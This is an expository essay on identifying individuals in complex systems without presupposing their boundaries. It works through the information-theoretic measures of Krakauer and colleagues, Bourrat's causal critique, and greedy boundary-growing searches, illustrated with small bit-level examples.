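# Identifying Individuals in Complex Systems Without Presupposing Their Boundaries

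## What does it mean to find an individual without assuming its boundary?

Biologists and complex systems researchers use "individual" to mean something they can count, tell apart from its surroundings and follow through time. Most research takes individuals as given. A physiologist measures an animal's metabolism, and an ecologist counts the trees in a plot, without first showing that the animal or the tree is one thing. In a smaller body of work, researchers start with measurements of a whole changing system, such as the concentrations of chemicals in a pool or the firing rates of neurons, and try to determine which of the measured quantities, if any, belong together as a unit.

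Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Individuals*, traces the question of what counts as an individual to botanists of the late 18th and early 19th centuries, who noticed that a small part of a plant can often regrow the whole. This suggests that the bud or the shoot may be the real plant, and an oak a population of them. Corals raised the same doubt, and Darwin puzzled over "compound" sea animals on the voyage of the Beagle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Individuals*, two historians who reviewed two hundred years of literature counted 23 criteria for being an individual or an organism.

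### Where familiar boundaries fail

In many ant species, a worker leaves no offspring, even though it looks like a complete animal. *Larger colony sizes favour greater division of labour between queens and workers* (Turner, Bell-Roberts and colleagues, 2026) classified 546 ant species and found that workers are completely sterile in 42% of them and can produce only sons in another 47%. More than a century ago, the entomologist William Morton Wheeler compared a colony's queens to an animal's germ line and its workers to the rest of the body. *Unexpected worker mating and colony-founding in a superorganism* still starts from that comparison. On that view, a worker is more like a skin cell than a whole animal, and the animal is the colony, even when its members are spread over several nests.

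Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, conclude from the ants that individuality does not require replication. They add that the colony as a whole does not replicate either. This second claim is more contestable, because whether a colony has offspring depends on what counts as a parent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists colonies of social insects among the things that reproduce and evolve.

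The boundary of a virus is hard to draw for a different reason. As Krakauer and colleagues describe it, a virus particle holds a largely inert genome that encodes only a small fraction of the proteins needed to make the next virus. The host cell supplies the rest. A boundary around the particle leaves out most of the machinery the virus needs to function, while one around the infected cell includes the host. Yet the virus replicates, adapts and keeps an identity distinct from its host's.

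The boundary of the human body is also open to question. Sender, Fuchs and Milo (2016), in *Revised Estimates for the Number of Human and Bacteria Cells*, estimated that a young man of 70 kg contains about 30 trillion human cells and 38 trillion bacteria, replacing the still-quoted ratio of ten bacteria to one human cell. Bacteria therefore make up more than half of his cells but only about 0.2 kg of his weight. Biologists disagree about whether to treat the host and its microbes as a single unit, called a "holobiont".

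### Criteria that begin with something bounded

Biologists have no shortage of criteria for deciding such cases, but the best-known ones sort things that somebody has already marked off.

The most common definition of an individual relies on replication. If individuals are things that make copies of themselves, we have to know what counts as one copy. Olson (2021) points out that the idea of a generation separates parents from offspring, and so divides life into individuals before any counting begins. Measuring a gene's frequency also requires knowing what counts as an individual, because an organism spreads its genes, in the evolutionary sense, only by producing more organisms, not by growing more cells that carry them. For example, an aspen grove often grows as a clone from a single tree, so anyone who wants to know whether its genes are becoming more common must first decide whether to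 count each trunk or the whole grove.

Defining individuals as the units on which natural selection acts still presupposes that we can pick them out. Godfrey-Smith's influential account, as quoted in Kranke (2024), *Do concepts of individuality account for individuation practices*, defines a Darwinian population as "a collection of causally connected individual things" that vary, differ in how much they reproduce, and pass on some of the variation. It takes the individuals as given, and only then can we ask whether selection acts on them. That works for explaining evolution, but it does not help someone who does not yet know what the individuals are.

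The immune criterion looks more promising because it can redraw a boundary. The philosopher Thomas Pradeu proposed that an organism includes whatever its immune system tolerates and excludes whatever it rejects. This counts many resident microbes as part of the organism and excludes infections, regardless of where the skin is. But applying the criterion requires knowing whose immune system to test. Kranke examines an experiment in which researchers infected stickleback fish with tapeworms and tracked the fishes' white blood cells for 98 days. The cells that attack parasites became more common at first, then less common after day 63, while the worms kept growing. Taken literally, the criterion would bring the worm closer to being part of the fish just as the fish was failing to control the infection. Nobody drew that conclusion, because the researchers had treated the fish and worm as two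 organisms before they isolated any cells. Kranke reads the immune response as confirming a division that the experiment had already assumed.

One way to find an individual is to look for a set of metabolic reactions that a membrane insulates from the reactions outside. This criterion fits cells well but does not fit ant colonies. Krakauer and colleagues suspect that membranes are one way some systems hold together, rather than what makes them individuals. The criterion also cannot be applied to a cellular automaton, which is a grid of squares that each change state by a fixed rule that depends on their neighbours. As Doubrovinski (2026) observes in *Individuality from information and intervention*, patterns on such a grid can move, persist and divide, yet they have no membrane or other built-in edge.

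One reply is that science does not need a single criterion. Kranke argues that concepts of individuality are models, adequate for some purposes and inadequate for others, so immunologists and evolutionary biologists can each keep their own. This seems right for people who study sticklebacks. It is less helpful to palaeontologists who study the soft-bodied animals of the Ediacaran Period, more than half a billion years ago. Nobody has seen these animals alive, so there is no ready-made concept of individuality for them, and according to Quanta Magazine's *What Is an Individual?*, palaeontologists still debate where one fossilised individual ends and the next begins.

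### Visitors to an exoplanet

In *The Information Theory of Individuality*, an early version of their work, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) imagine visitors to an exoplanet who have a quantitative survey of the planet but know very little about its life forms. Ideally, the visitors would have a procedure that takes in the measurements and returns the individuals. Krakauer and his colleagues compare the task to separating figure from ground in a picture when nobody has traced the outline in advance and the background may carry as much information as the object. The visitors must also be prepared to find no individuals. Ant colonies and viruses may turn out to be individuals in name only, called that because people tend to see certain collections as things.

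For such a procedure Krakauer and colleagues make three proposals:

- Individuality comes in degrees. Some processes may have more of it than others, as a blood cell acts more independently than a neuron.
- It can occur at any level of organisation. Molecules, cells, colonies and societies all start as candidates, and the organism has no privileged place.
- It can be nested. An organelle may be an individual inside a cell that is an individual inside a body.

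These are decisions about what a method should allow, not discoveries. They fit the hard cases well, since nobody has to choose between the ant and the colony, but they make individuals harder to count. Olson's point about gene frequencies was that evolutionary biology needs individuals it can count. A quantity that varies by degrees gives a count only after somebody chooses a threshold, or a rule for preferring one candidate to its neighbours.

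Maxwell Ramstead, a researcher who works on a rival approach, objects to the definition's generality. He told Quanta Magazine that a definition that applies equally well to any kind of system must also explain how a living thing maintains its own boundary if it is to distinguish organisms from hurricanes. Krakauer accepts tornadoes as individuals, sustained almost entirely by their surroundings. To some extent their aims differ, since Ramstead is looking for living units while Krakauer is looking for units of any kind, which should include the living ones.

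### A common model

The visitors start with *n* microvariables, the quantities they measure before any grouping. Each has a value at every time step, and the list of all *n* values is the state of the whole system. Someone has to choose these quantities and the length of the time step, and the choice matters. The simplest assumption about how the system changes is that it follows a Markov process, meaning that the probabilities of its next state depend only on its present state.

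A candidate individual is then a selection of microvariables. Call the selected ones the system, *S*, and all the others the environment, *E*. The boundary between them need not be a surface in space, because it is only a division of the list. In the model that Krakauer and colleagues use, two rules govern the changes. One, φ, gives the probability of each next state of the system, and the other, ψ, does so for the environment. Both take the present states of *S* and *E* as inputs:

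P(Sₜ₊₁ = s′, Eₜ₊₁ = e′ | Sₜ = s, Eₜ = e) = φ(e, s; s′) · ψ(s, e; e′)

The multiplication sign reflects the assumption that, within a single step, randomness affects the system and the environment independently. Any coordination between them must therefore come from the states they were already in. A starting distribution, which gives the probability of each initial state, completes the model.

Nothing in the model favours one division over another. Each of the *n* microvariables can go into *S* or *E*, which gives 2ⁿ − 2 divisions after excluding the two that leave one side empty. That is 2 divisions for two microvariables, 6 for three, and 1,048,574 for twenty. A hundred microvariables, a modest number for a survey of a planet, allow about 1.3 × 10³⁰. These figures count only the ways to separate one system from everything else. There are more than 51 trillion ways to sort twenty microvariables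 into any number of non-overlapping groups (a *partition* of the set).

Each of these divisions is a hypothesis. Calling some microvariables *S* lets us test whether they form an individual without assuming that they do.

### Entropy and information, with coins

A test needs a number that we can calculate for any way of dividing the system. Most methods in this field take this number from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to describe how much of a message gets through a noisy channel. The sender and receiver can be two telephones, a parent and its offspring, or one organism at two moments. Krakauer and colleagues use the last case. If a collection of variables transmits a lot of information about itself to its own future, they take that as evidence that it is an individual.

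The entropy of a variable *X* measures how uncertain its value is, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over the possible values. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0, since nobody learns anything from tossing it. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits.

Mutual information measures how many bits of uncertainty about one variable disappear when one learns another:

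I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about *Y* that remains after learning *X*. Suppose Ann tosses a fair coin and Ben writes down the result. If Ben never makes a mistake, the coin and the note share 1 bit of information. If he writes the wrong side one time in ten, the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, the same as for the biased coin, and the coin and the note share about 0.53 bits. If he tosses his own coin and writes down that result instead, Ann's coin and the note share no information.

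Conditional mutual information asks what *X* adds about *Y* for someone who already knows a third variable, *Z*:

I(X; Y | Z) = H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X, Z)

Let *X* and *Z* be two independent fair coin flips, and let *Y* be a lamp that lights when they match. An observer who sees only *X* learns nothing about the lamp, because *Z* is as likely to match *X* as not, so I(X; Y) is 0. An observer who has already seen *Z* can work out the lamp's state from *X*, so I(X; Y | Z) is 1 bit. Knowing a third variable can also reduce the information that two others share. If Ben and Carla both write down the result of Ann's fair coin flip without error, their notes share 1 bit, but someone who has seen the coin learns nothing more about Carla's note by reading Ben's.

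All three quantities depend on how often each state occurs as well as on the rules of change. *Quantifying system-environment synergistic information by effective information decomposition* (2025) raises this as a weakness of Krakauer and colleagues' approach. A bit that keeps its value from one step to the next but always starts at 0 has no entropy, so it transmits no information to its own future. *Which Structures Carry Information?* (2024), a study of heredity in digital evolution, similarly notes that the individuality measures need a joint probability distribution over system and environment through time, which a description of the mechanism alone does not supply. An example is therefore incomplete without a starting distribution.

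### Two pairs of bits

The smallest system with a boundary to find has two microvariables, *X* and *Y*. Each is a bit, either 0 or 1, and two independent tosses of a fair coin set their starting values, so each of the four joint states has probability ¼. In the *self-copying pair*, each bit keeps its value at every step. In the *swapping pair*, the two bits exchange values at every step.

| Present state (X, Y) | Next state, self-copying pair | Next state, swapping pair |
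|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

A snapshot is not enough to distinguish the pairs. At any single moment both look like two unrelated fair coins, with 1 bit of entropy each, so they can differ only in how one moment leads to the next. Even a complete history may not be enough, because a pair that starts at 0, 0 stays there forever under either rule. Doubrovinski proves more generally that two different cellular automaton rules can produce exactly the same history, containing the same two copies of an object, even though a disturbance of the first copy reaches the second under only one of them. The random start avoids this problem here because the two bits differ half of the time, and the rules then give different results.

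With two microvariables, the only ways to divide system from environment are to take *X* as the system and *Y* as its environment, or the reverse. One can also treat both bits as a single candidate with no environment. The self-copying pair seems to contain two individuals, since neither bit affects the other, though one may doubt whether a bit that never changes is much of an individual. The number is harder to settle for the swapping pair. Each bit gets its next value entirely from the other, which suggests one individual made of both, but the two values also persist and only change places.

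## How does a system's ability to predict itself measure individuality?

To test whether a candidate system *S* carries information into its own future, Krakauer and colleagues first calculate how much the present states of *S* and its environment *E* together reveal about the system's next state:

I(Sₜ, Eₜ; Sₜ₊₁) = H(Sₜ₊₁) − H(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Eₜ)

A high value does not make *S* an individual, because all of the information may come from *E*. We have to divide the total between *S* and *E*, and there are two equally correct ways to do it.

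### Two ways to divide the information

Imagine an observer who learns the state of the system first and the state of the environment second. Learning *S* removes some uncertainty about the system's next state, and learning *E* then removes some more. The total is the sum of the two reductions:

I(Sₜ, Eₜ; Sₜ₊₁) = I(Sₜ₊₁; Sₜ) + I(Sₜ₊₁; Eₜ | Sₜ)

An observer who learns the environment first ends up knowing just as much, but the steps have different sizes:

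I(Sₜ, Eₜ; Sₜ₊₁) = I(Sₜ₊₁; Eₜ) + I(Sₜ₊₁; Sₜ | Eₜ)

The order matters when *S* and *E* carry some of the same information, because whichever comes first gets the credit for it. Krakauer and colleagues name three of the four terms and associate each with a form of individuality:

- *Self-prediction*, A* = I(Sₜ₊₁; Sₜ), measures organismal individuality. It gives the system credit for everything that its own state predicts.
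- *Conditional self-prediction*, A = I(Sₜ₊₁; Sₜ | Eₜ), measures colonial individuality. It counts only what the system's state adds once the environment's state is known. Their example is microbes, which share little information with their surroundings.
- *Non-closure*, nC = I(Sₜ₊₁; Eₜ | Sₜ), measures environmentally determined individuality. It counts what the environment adds once the system's state is known. Their example is a vortex that a temperature gradient produces in a fluid.

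Bourrat (2024), in *Adding causality to the information-theoretic perspective on individuality*, calls the remaining term, I(Sₜ₊₁; Eₜ), environmental influence. Since both sums equal the same total, the four terms always satisfy

A* + nC = A + I(Sₜ₊₁; Eₜ)

A and A* come from earlier work on autonomy, the degree to which a system determines its own states. Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues described both measures in a 2006 working paper, and the published version, *Autonomy* (2008), explains when to use each. A works well when the system cannot influence its environment and the two do not act synergistically. A* is better when the system fully controls its environment. A beaver fits neither description, since it builds the pond and the pond then affects the beaver. In such cases, according to the paper, it remains ambiguous whether the system or the environment caused the correlations an observer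 sees.

Informational closure, the case nC = 0, is easy to mistake for isolation. The environment may still act on a closed system, as long as the system's own state already predicts the effect. Closure also means that the system's history adds nothing to its present state as a predictor. Krakauer and colleagues proved this in 2014 by splitting nC again:

nC = I(Sₜ₊₁; Sₜ₋₁ | Sₜ) + I(Sₜ₊₁; Eₜ | Sₜ₋₁, Sₜ)

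Neither term can be negative, so if nC is 0, both terms are 0 and the previous state adds nothing. The reverse does not hold: if a bit copies a fresh coin toss at every step, its history doesn't help predict it, even though it depends completely on its environment.

### Four rules for one bit

The measures are easiest to compare when *S* and *E* are one bit each. In the first three rules below, a new fair coin toss sets *E* at every step. In the last rule, *E* never changes, and *S* starts equal to *E*. XOR, short for "exclusive or", gives 0 when two bits match and 1 when they differ.

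| Rule for the next S | A* | A | nC | I(Sₜ₊₁; Eₜ) | A* − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S copies itself | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S copies an independent E | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| S becomes S XOR E | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| S copies an E that always equals S | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When *S* copies itself, its present value determines its next value, and the environment has no effect. When *S* copies an independent *E*, its present value doesn't help predict its next value, and the whole bit of information comes from the environment. The pairs of bits introduced earlier fall under these two cases. Each bit of the self-copying pair has A* = 1, A = 1 and nC = 0, and each bit of the swapping pair has A* = 0, A = 0 and nC = 1.

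XOR works like the earlier lamp that lights when two coins match, except that the output is reversed. Knowing S alone doesn't help predict the next state, so A* is 0, but S and E together determine it, so A is 1. nC is 1 for the same reason.

When *E* always equals *S*, either one predicts the next state perfectly. Self-prediction is 1 bit, but A is 0 because learning *S* adds nothing once the observer knows *E*. Likewise, nC is 0 because learning *E* adds nothing once the observer knows *S*.

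All four rules have the same total of 1 bit, and anyone who knows both *S* and *E* can predict the next state with certainty.

Krakauer and colleagues call the difference A* − A *non-trivial informational closure*. Rearranging the equation above shows why:

A* − A = I(Sₜ₊₁; Eₜ) − nC

A system can be trivially closed by having nothing to do with its environment, as when *S* copies itself. The difference is then 0. The difference is large when the environment predicts the system's next state but adds nothing to what the system's own state predicts. Biehl and Kanai (2020), in *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter*, trace the idea to an earlier paper by Bertschinger and colleagues. Albantakis (2021) writes in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* that it is meant to capture how far a system models its environment.

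She warns that a high value does not guarantee closure. Suppose *E* keeps its value nine times in ten and *S* always copies *E*, one step behind. Then A* is about 0.53 bits, A is 0 and nC is about 0.47 bits. The difference A* − A is about 0.53 bits, even though the environment supplies nearly half a bit of new information at every step. *S* also hardly seems to be a model of its environment, since it only repeats *E* one step late.

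### Shared, unique and synergistic information

A* and A disagree because each combines different sorts of information. Krakauer and colleagues therefore use a finer split, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, with four parts. *Shared* information about the next state is available from either *S* or *E*. Some information is *unique* to *S*, and some is unique to *E*. *Synergistic* information is available only to someone who knows both. The four terms from the two chain rules then become

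A* = shared + unique to S

A = synergistic + unique to S

nC = synergistic + unique to E

I(Sₜ₊₁; Eₜ) = shared + unique to E

Each of the four rules contains only one part. The bit is unique to *S* when *S* copies itself, unique to *E* when *S* copies an independent *E*, synergistic under XOR, and shared when *E* always equals *S*. It also follows that A* − A equals shared information minus synergistic information.

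Shannon's quantities do not generally determine the four parts, because they give only three independent numbers (the total, A* and the environmental influence) for four unknowns. For example, a system might have two bits, a memory that keeps its value and a sensor that copies a fresh coin toss from the environment. A* and I(Sₜ₊₁; Eₜ) are then both 1 bit, and the total is 2 bits. The natural reading is that one bit is unique to the system and the other to the environment, but the equations also allow 1 shared bit, 1 synergistic bit and no unique information. Ruling out the second solution requires an additional definition.

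Researchers have not agreed on a formula for the parts of this split. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (Harder, Salge and Polani, 2012) defines shared information through projections in the space of probability distributions. Lizier, Bertschinger and colleagues (2018) edited a journal issue on the problem, *Information Decomposition of Target Effects from Multi-Source Interactions*. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge the dispute and use the split to support their intuitions without committing to a formula. A*, A and nC do not depend on the outcome of the dispute because each is defined using ordinary mutual information, but the biological interpretation is more sensitive to it.

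On that interpretation, shared information is what an organism has acquired about its surroundings through adaptation or learning, unique information is private memory, and synergistic information reflects regulation through continuing interaction. Krakauer and colleagues even describe A* − A as a contest between nature and nurture, in which a large value favors nature. These are suggestions about what the terms might mean in a living thing. The equations do not distinguish inherited information from information the system has just acquired.

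The labels have also changed. In 2014, Krakauer and colleagues expected single organisms to have a high A, and communities or colonies to have a high A* − A, because members of a community interact synergistically. That expectation contradicts their own equation, because synergy lowers A* − A, as the XOR rule shows. In 2020 they applied the word "colonial" to A instead. This is an improvement, but the change suggests that the names are less precise than the mathematics.

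### A simulation with two units

To see how the measures behave between the pure cases, Krakauer and colleagues simulated two units, *S* and *E*, that each take the value −1 or +1. The probability that the system's next state is +1 is

P(Sₜ₊₁ = +1 | s, e) = 1 / (1 + exp[−2(δ + αs + βe + γse)])

When the sum in the inner brackets is 0, the two possible next states are equally likely. The further the sum is from 0, the more predictable the next state is. The parameter α sets how strongly the system follows its own previous state, β how strongly it follows the environment, and γ how strongly it follows their product *se*, which is +1 when the units match and −1 when they differ. The constant δ is a bias towards one value. A large α on its own makes *S* repeat its previous state, a large β makes it copy *E*, and a large γ gives the XOR rule with the outputs reversed.

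The environment follows an equation of the same form. In one set of runs all its couplings were 0, so *E* was random. In the other, *E* had a memory (its own α was 2) and kept its value about 98% of the time.

With γ at 0, Krakauer and colleagues found that both A* and A were most visible at high values of α and β, where the organismal and colonial forms were hard to tell apart. The formula suggests that high values of both measures depend mainly on α. In a random environment with a large α and a small β, the system copies itself and both measures approach 1 bit. If α and β are equally large, they cancel whenever *S* and *E* differ, which makes both possible next states equally likely. A* is then only about 0.19 bits and A about 0.31 bits.

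Giving the environment a memory changed the results for systems with a strong β and a low γ, which now had a high A* and a low A and nC. Krakauer and colleagues interpret this as adaptation, in which the system has internalised information that used to flow in from outside. But the rule for *S* is the same in both environments. If β is large enough for *S* to copy *E* almost perfectly, A* rises from 0 in the random environment to about 0.87 bits in the one with memory, and nC falls from 1 bit to about 0.13. The only difference is that *E* now varies slowly, so the last value *S* copied usually still holds.

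As γ rose, A* and A diverged. A was highest at low α and β, where the system's next state depended on how *S* and *E* combined. A* shrank and remained appreciable only where α was high. nC, which had behaved differently from A at low γ, became almost indistinguishable from it. When γ was 0, the total information was smallest at low α and β, because nothing then influenced the next state, but when γ was 5 it was largest there, because the product of the two states almost always determined the next one. These changes match the move towards XOR, with its scores of 0, 1 and 1.

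The simulation shows that the measures respond sensibly to known couplings. It does not show that they can find an individual, because Krakauer and colleagues chose in advance which unit was *S*. (They separately suggest finding a system's edge by adding one variable at a time.) The simulation also omits the situation for which they recommend A*, a system in control of its environment, because the couplings from *S* to *E* were 0 in both sets of runs.

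### Prediction without influence

Bourrat objects that all three measures capture only association, although the idea behind them is causal. He takes "an individual propagates information" to mean that its earlier states help cause its later ones. Mutual information between those states cannot establish this, because the environment may be causing both.

A system's present state can predict its next state without causing it. Under the rule in which *S* copies an *E* that always equals it, *S* predicts its next state perfectly and gets the highest possible A*. But if someone flipped *S*, the next step would restore it from *E*. Similarly, the shape of a tree's shadow now is an excellent guide to its shape a second from now, but only because the tree and the sun are still there.

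Bourrat's alternative uses interventions. In a randomised trial, doctors assign treatments by lottery so that nothing else about a patient correlates with the treatment. Setting the system's state at random does the same for *S* and *E*, and any remaining connection between the present *S* and the next one must then be an effect. He defines

Â = I(Sₜ₊₁; Ŝₜ)

where the hat marks a variable that someone has set. The value depends on how often the experimenter chooses each setting. Bourrat allows several choices, including a uniform distribution and the frequencies that occur in the population under study. With each setting equally likely, Â is 1 bit when *S* copies itself and 0 when *S* copies an *E* that always equals it, as one would hope.

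Observers who cannot intervene can sometimes calculate what an intervention would do. If *E* is the only common cause, they take the probabilities of the next state for each value of *E* and average them:

P(s′ | ŝ) = Σₑ P(e) · P(s′ | s, e)

Because this calculation conditions on *E*, Bourrat concludes that Â equals A, or I(Sₜ₊₁; Sₜ | Eₜ), in the model that Krakauer and colleagues use. He does not claim that they are equal in every model. If a system affects part of its environment within a time step, and that part then affects the system, conditioning on the whole environment removes some of the system's own influence.

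The equality fails even in the original model. Under the XOR rule with a fair environment, A is 1 bit but Â is 0. If an experimenter sets *S* to 0, the next state equals *E*, and if she sets *S* to 1, the next state is the opposite of *E*. Either way, the next state is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so her choice doesn't change its probabilities.

The mistake is to average the probabilities over *E* before calculating the information, as we do to get Â. To get A, we calculate the information separately for each value of *E* and then average the results. Under XOR, *S* has opposite effects in the two environments, and averaging the probabilities first cancels them. When *S* and *E* are independent, as they are here, there is no common cause to remove, and Â with the system's usual frequencies equals A*, the measure Bourrat set out to replace.

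Holding *E* fixed restores the effect. The next state equals the value the experimenter gave *S* when *E* is held at 0, and the opposite value when *E* is held at 1. Her setting determines the next state in both environments, so the effect averages 1 bit across them.

The equality can also fail in the other direction. Suppose *S* and *E* each copy themselves, and *E* happens to start equal to *S*. A is 0, since anyone who knows *E* already knows *S*. But *S* determines its own next state, so Â is 1 bit.

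| Rule for the next S | A* | A | Â | Effect of S with E held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S copies itself, E independent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| S copies an independent E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S becomes S XOR E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| S copies an E that always equals S | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S copies itself, E always equals S | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The bottom two rows have the same A* and A, and no amount of passive observation would distinguish them. The averaging formula does not help either, because it requires the probability of the next state when *S* and *E* differ, and they never do.

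Under XOR, either causal measure is defensible. A one-time pad uses the same operation to combine a message with a random key, and nobody can read the result without the key. Similarly, the system's present state affects its next state, but nobody can recover the present state from the next one without a record of the environment. A value of 0 seems right if an individual must carry its information by itself, while 1 seems right if its state only has to make a difference in whatever environment it meets.

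### Earlier causal measures

Ay and Polani worked out the version with *E* held fixed well before Bourrat, in *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (2006; published in a journal in 2008). They compare the problem to tracing a river by adding a dye that does not occur naturally in the water. In their method, an intervention serves as the dye. They define the *information flow* from one variable to another as the information between them when someone sets the first, optionally while also setting other variables.

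One of Ay and Polani's examples shows how holding a variable fixed can reveal an effect. Two bits, *X* and *Y*, copy a coin toss *W*, and a third bit, *Z*, is *X* XOR *Y*. Since *X* and *Y* always match, *Z* is always 0, and changing *W* has no effect on it. If *Y* is held fixed, however, changing *W* alters only *X*, and the flow from *W* to *Z* becomes 1 bit. With water, blocking one channel never creates a flow through another that had none. They conclude that intuitions about the flow of matter are a poor guide to the flow of information.

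The two bits that swap values can instead start at either 0, 1 or 1, 0. An observer then sees each bit alternate forever, which is the same record that two bits would produce if each inverted itself and ignored the other. Under either mechanism, A* is 1 bit, while A and nC are both 0. With *S* held fixed, however, the information flow from *E* to *S* is 1 bit for the swapping bits and 0 for the inverting ones. When all four starting states were equally likely, the same swapping rule gave 0 for A* and A and 1 bit for nC, so changing only the starting distribution turns an environmentally determined bit into an organismal one.

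Measurement remains difficult even with interventions. In another example, Ay and Polani keep the observed probabilities the same but change what would happen in combinations of states that never occur, and the information flow drops from 1 bit to about 0.31. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) makes the more basic criticism that information flow and several other measures violate natural requirements for causal strength in networks of three variables or fewer. It proposes instead using interventions to cut individual connections and measuring how much the overall probabilities change.

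Bertschinger and colleagues defined causal versions of both A and A* in *Autonomy* (2008). As Albantakis describes it, their causal A* involves setting the system to each state as often as that state ordinarily occurs, which makes it the same as Bourrat's Â with one of the distributions he permits. Bourrat acknowledges that his measure is similar to these earlier ones, and is surprised that Krakauer and colleagues did not build on them, because three of the five had worked on *Autonomy*. Interventions have a much larger role in integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness.

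One practical reason to prefer association is that Bertschinger and colleagues offer their causal measure for cases in which the structure of the interactions is already known. Visitors to an exoplanet who have only a survey do not know that structure and may not be able to experiment. Bertschinger and colleagues also warn that synergy remains a problem even with a causal measure, because neither the system nor the environment alone determines the outcome. This happens with XOR, where Â and A differ.

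### Three kinds of individual, or one?

Bourrat does not think A*, A and nC describe three kinds of individual. He accepts that biologists may need several concepts of individuality for different purposes. But Krakauer and colleagues derive all three measures from one idea, that individuals propagate information through time, so it is fair to ask which measure captures that idea best.

Bourrat rejects nC as a measure of individuality because it relates the environment to the system, while individuality on this definition concerns the system's relation to itself. A low nC is also not good evidence of individuality. A bit that randomly sets its own value at every step has an nC of 0 because the environment adds no information, but the bit also carries no information from one step to the next. He would keep nC as a measure of how sensitive a system is to its surroundings.

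This part of his argument is persuasive, and Krakauer and colleagues once took a similar view. In 2014 they wrote that a high nC suggests that the unit of analysis is wrong because it is a collection of poorly integrated components. By 2020 they treated a high nC as the mark of a form of individual, although the definition of nC had not changed.

Bourrat is less convincing when he supposes that Krakauer and colleagues would agree with him about passive systems. He says that a system is a reconstructed entity, not an individual, if its environment rebuilds it at each step and it has no power to change its own future. Yet Krakauer accepts tornadoes as individuals, and the 2020 paper includes vortices among the things that nC should pick up. They disagree about whether an individual must help to cause its own persistence, and calculating A* or Â will not settle that question.

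For those who think that it must, A* is inadequate, because a bit that only copies its environment can get the maximum score. Bourrat ranks A above A*, and Â above both. The XOR rule makes that ranking harder to accept, since A detects a dependence there that Â misses. Even if researchers agreed on a single causal concept of individuality, they would still have to choose between Â, which is 0 for the XOR bit, and the effect with *E* held fixed, which is as high for the XOR bit as for a bit that copies itself.

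## Where does the boundary fall when a candidate is enlarged?

The visitors to an exoplanet may have too many possible divisions to score them all, whichever measure they use. Krakauer and colleagues suggest starting with a small candidate and enlarging it as long as its scores improve.

### Growing a candidate

The search moves microvariables from the environment to the system and checks the result each time:

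1. Pick a starting system *S*, which may be a single microvariable, and call the rest *E*.
2. Calculate the system's self-prediction, A*, and its non-closure, nC. (Conditional self-prediction, A, can take the place of A*.)
3. Move part of *E* into the system. Call this part ΔS, and call the environment that remains E′.
4. Recalculate both numbers. Keep ΔS if A* has risen and nC has fallen. Otherwise, return it to the environment.
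5. Try other microvariables, and stop when no addition passes.

With twenty microvariables, adding one at a time takes at most 190 trials from any given start, while testing every possible division would take more than a million.

For Krakauer and colleagues (2014), the individual is the largest set reached before further additions stop improving predictions of what it will do. They expected that if a candidate animal consists only of a motor system, adding its metabolism and behaviour would greatly improve these predictions, but adding the limbs of a second animal, or the metabolism of the species it eats, probably would not.

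Suppose the search starts with *X* in each of the two pairs of bits. In the swapping pair, adding *Y* raises A* from 0 to 2 bits and lowers nC from 1 bit to 0, so the search keeps *Y*. In the self-copying pair, adding *Y* raises A* from 1 bit to 2, although neither bit affects the other, and nC is 0 before and after. A search that used only A* would therefore merge two unrelated bits into one individual.

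### Why self-prediction never falls

Krakauer and colleagues found the reason themselves. The enlarged system's self-prediction is

A*′ = A* + I(ΔSₜ₊₁; Sₜ | Sₜ₊₁) + I(Sₜ₊₁, ΔSₜ₊₁; ΔSₜ | Sₜ)

The first added term is the information that the old system's present state gives about the newcomer's next state, once the old system's next state is known. The second is what the newcomer's present state adds to predictions of the enlarged system. Neither can be negative, so enlarging the system never lowers A*. Expanding A also adds two terms that cannot be negative. In the self-copying pair, the first term is 0 and the second is 1 bit, because *Y* predicts itself.

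This also shows what is wrong with the example of the second animal. Its limbs don't help predict the first animal, but A*′ measures how well the enlarged system predicts all of itself, including the new limbs. Their current positions are good predictors of their positions a moment later, so A* rises. Adding almost anything with some memory of its own has this effect, and no candidate can score higher than the set of everything the visitors measured.

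Krakauer and colleagues conclude that a precise boundary would need a penalty on the size of the system, but they do not propose a particular one. In 2014 they presented the search as an algorithm for identifying individuals, but by 2020 they had left an optimal algorithm to future work and described their measures as different informational "windows" on individuality.

### Can non-closure stop the search?

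Unlike A*, non-closure can move in either direction:

nC′ = nC − I(Sₜ₊₁; ΔSₜ | Sₜ) + I(ΔSₜ₊₁; E′ₜ | ΔSₜ, Sₜ₊₁, Sₜ)

The subtracted term is the information that ΔS supplied to the system from outside. The added term is the new information that the remaining environment supplies to ΔS. nC can therefore fall only if ΔS helps to predict the old system. This holds for *Y* in the swapping pair but not in the self-copying pair, so a search that requires both conditions gives the intuitive answer for each.

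A search that adds one bit at a time can fail with only three bits. Suppose the bits sit in a ring and each takes its neighbour's value at every step, so that *Y* copies *X*, *Z* copies *Y* and *X* copies *Z*. All three start with independent coin tosses. *X* alone has an A* of 0 and an nC of 1 bit. Adding either of the others raises A* to 1 bit but leaves nC at 1, because the pair still depends on the third bit. The search rejects both additions and stops, even though the full ring has an A* of 3 bits and an nC of 0. We could let the search add several bits at once, but the number of possible additions would grow as fast as the number of divisions. We could also accept additions that leave nC unchanged, but the search would then merge the self-copying pair.

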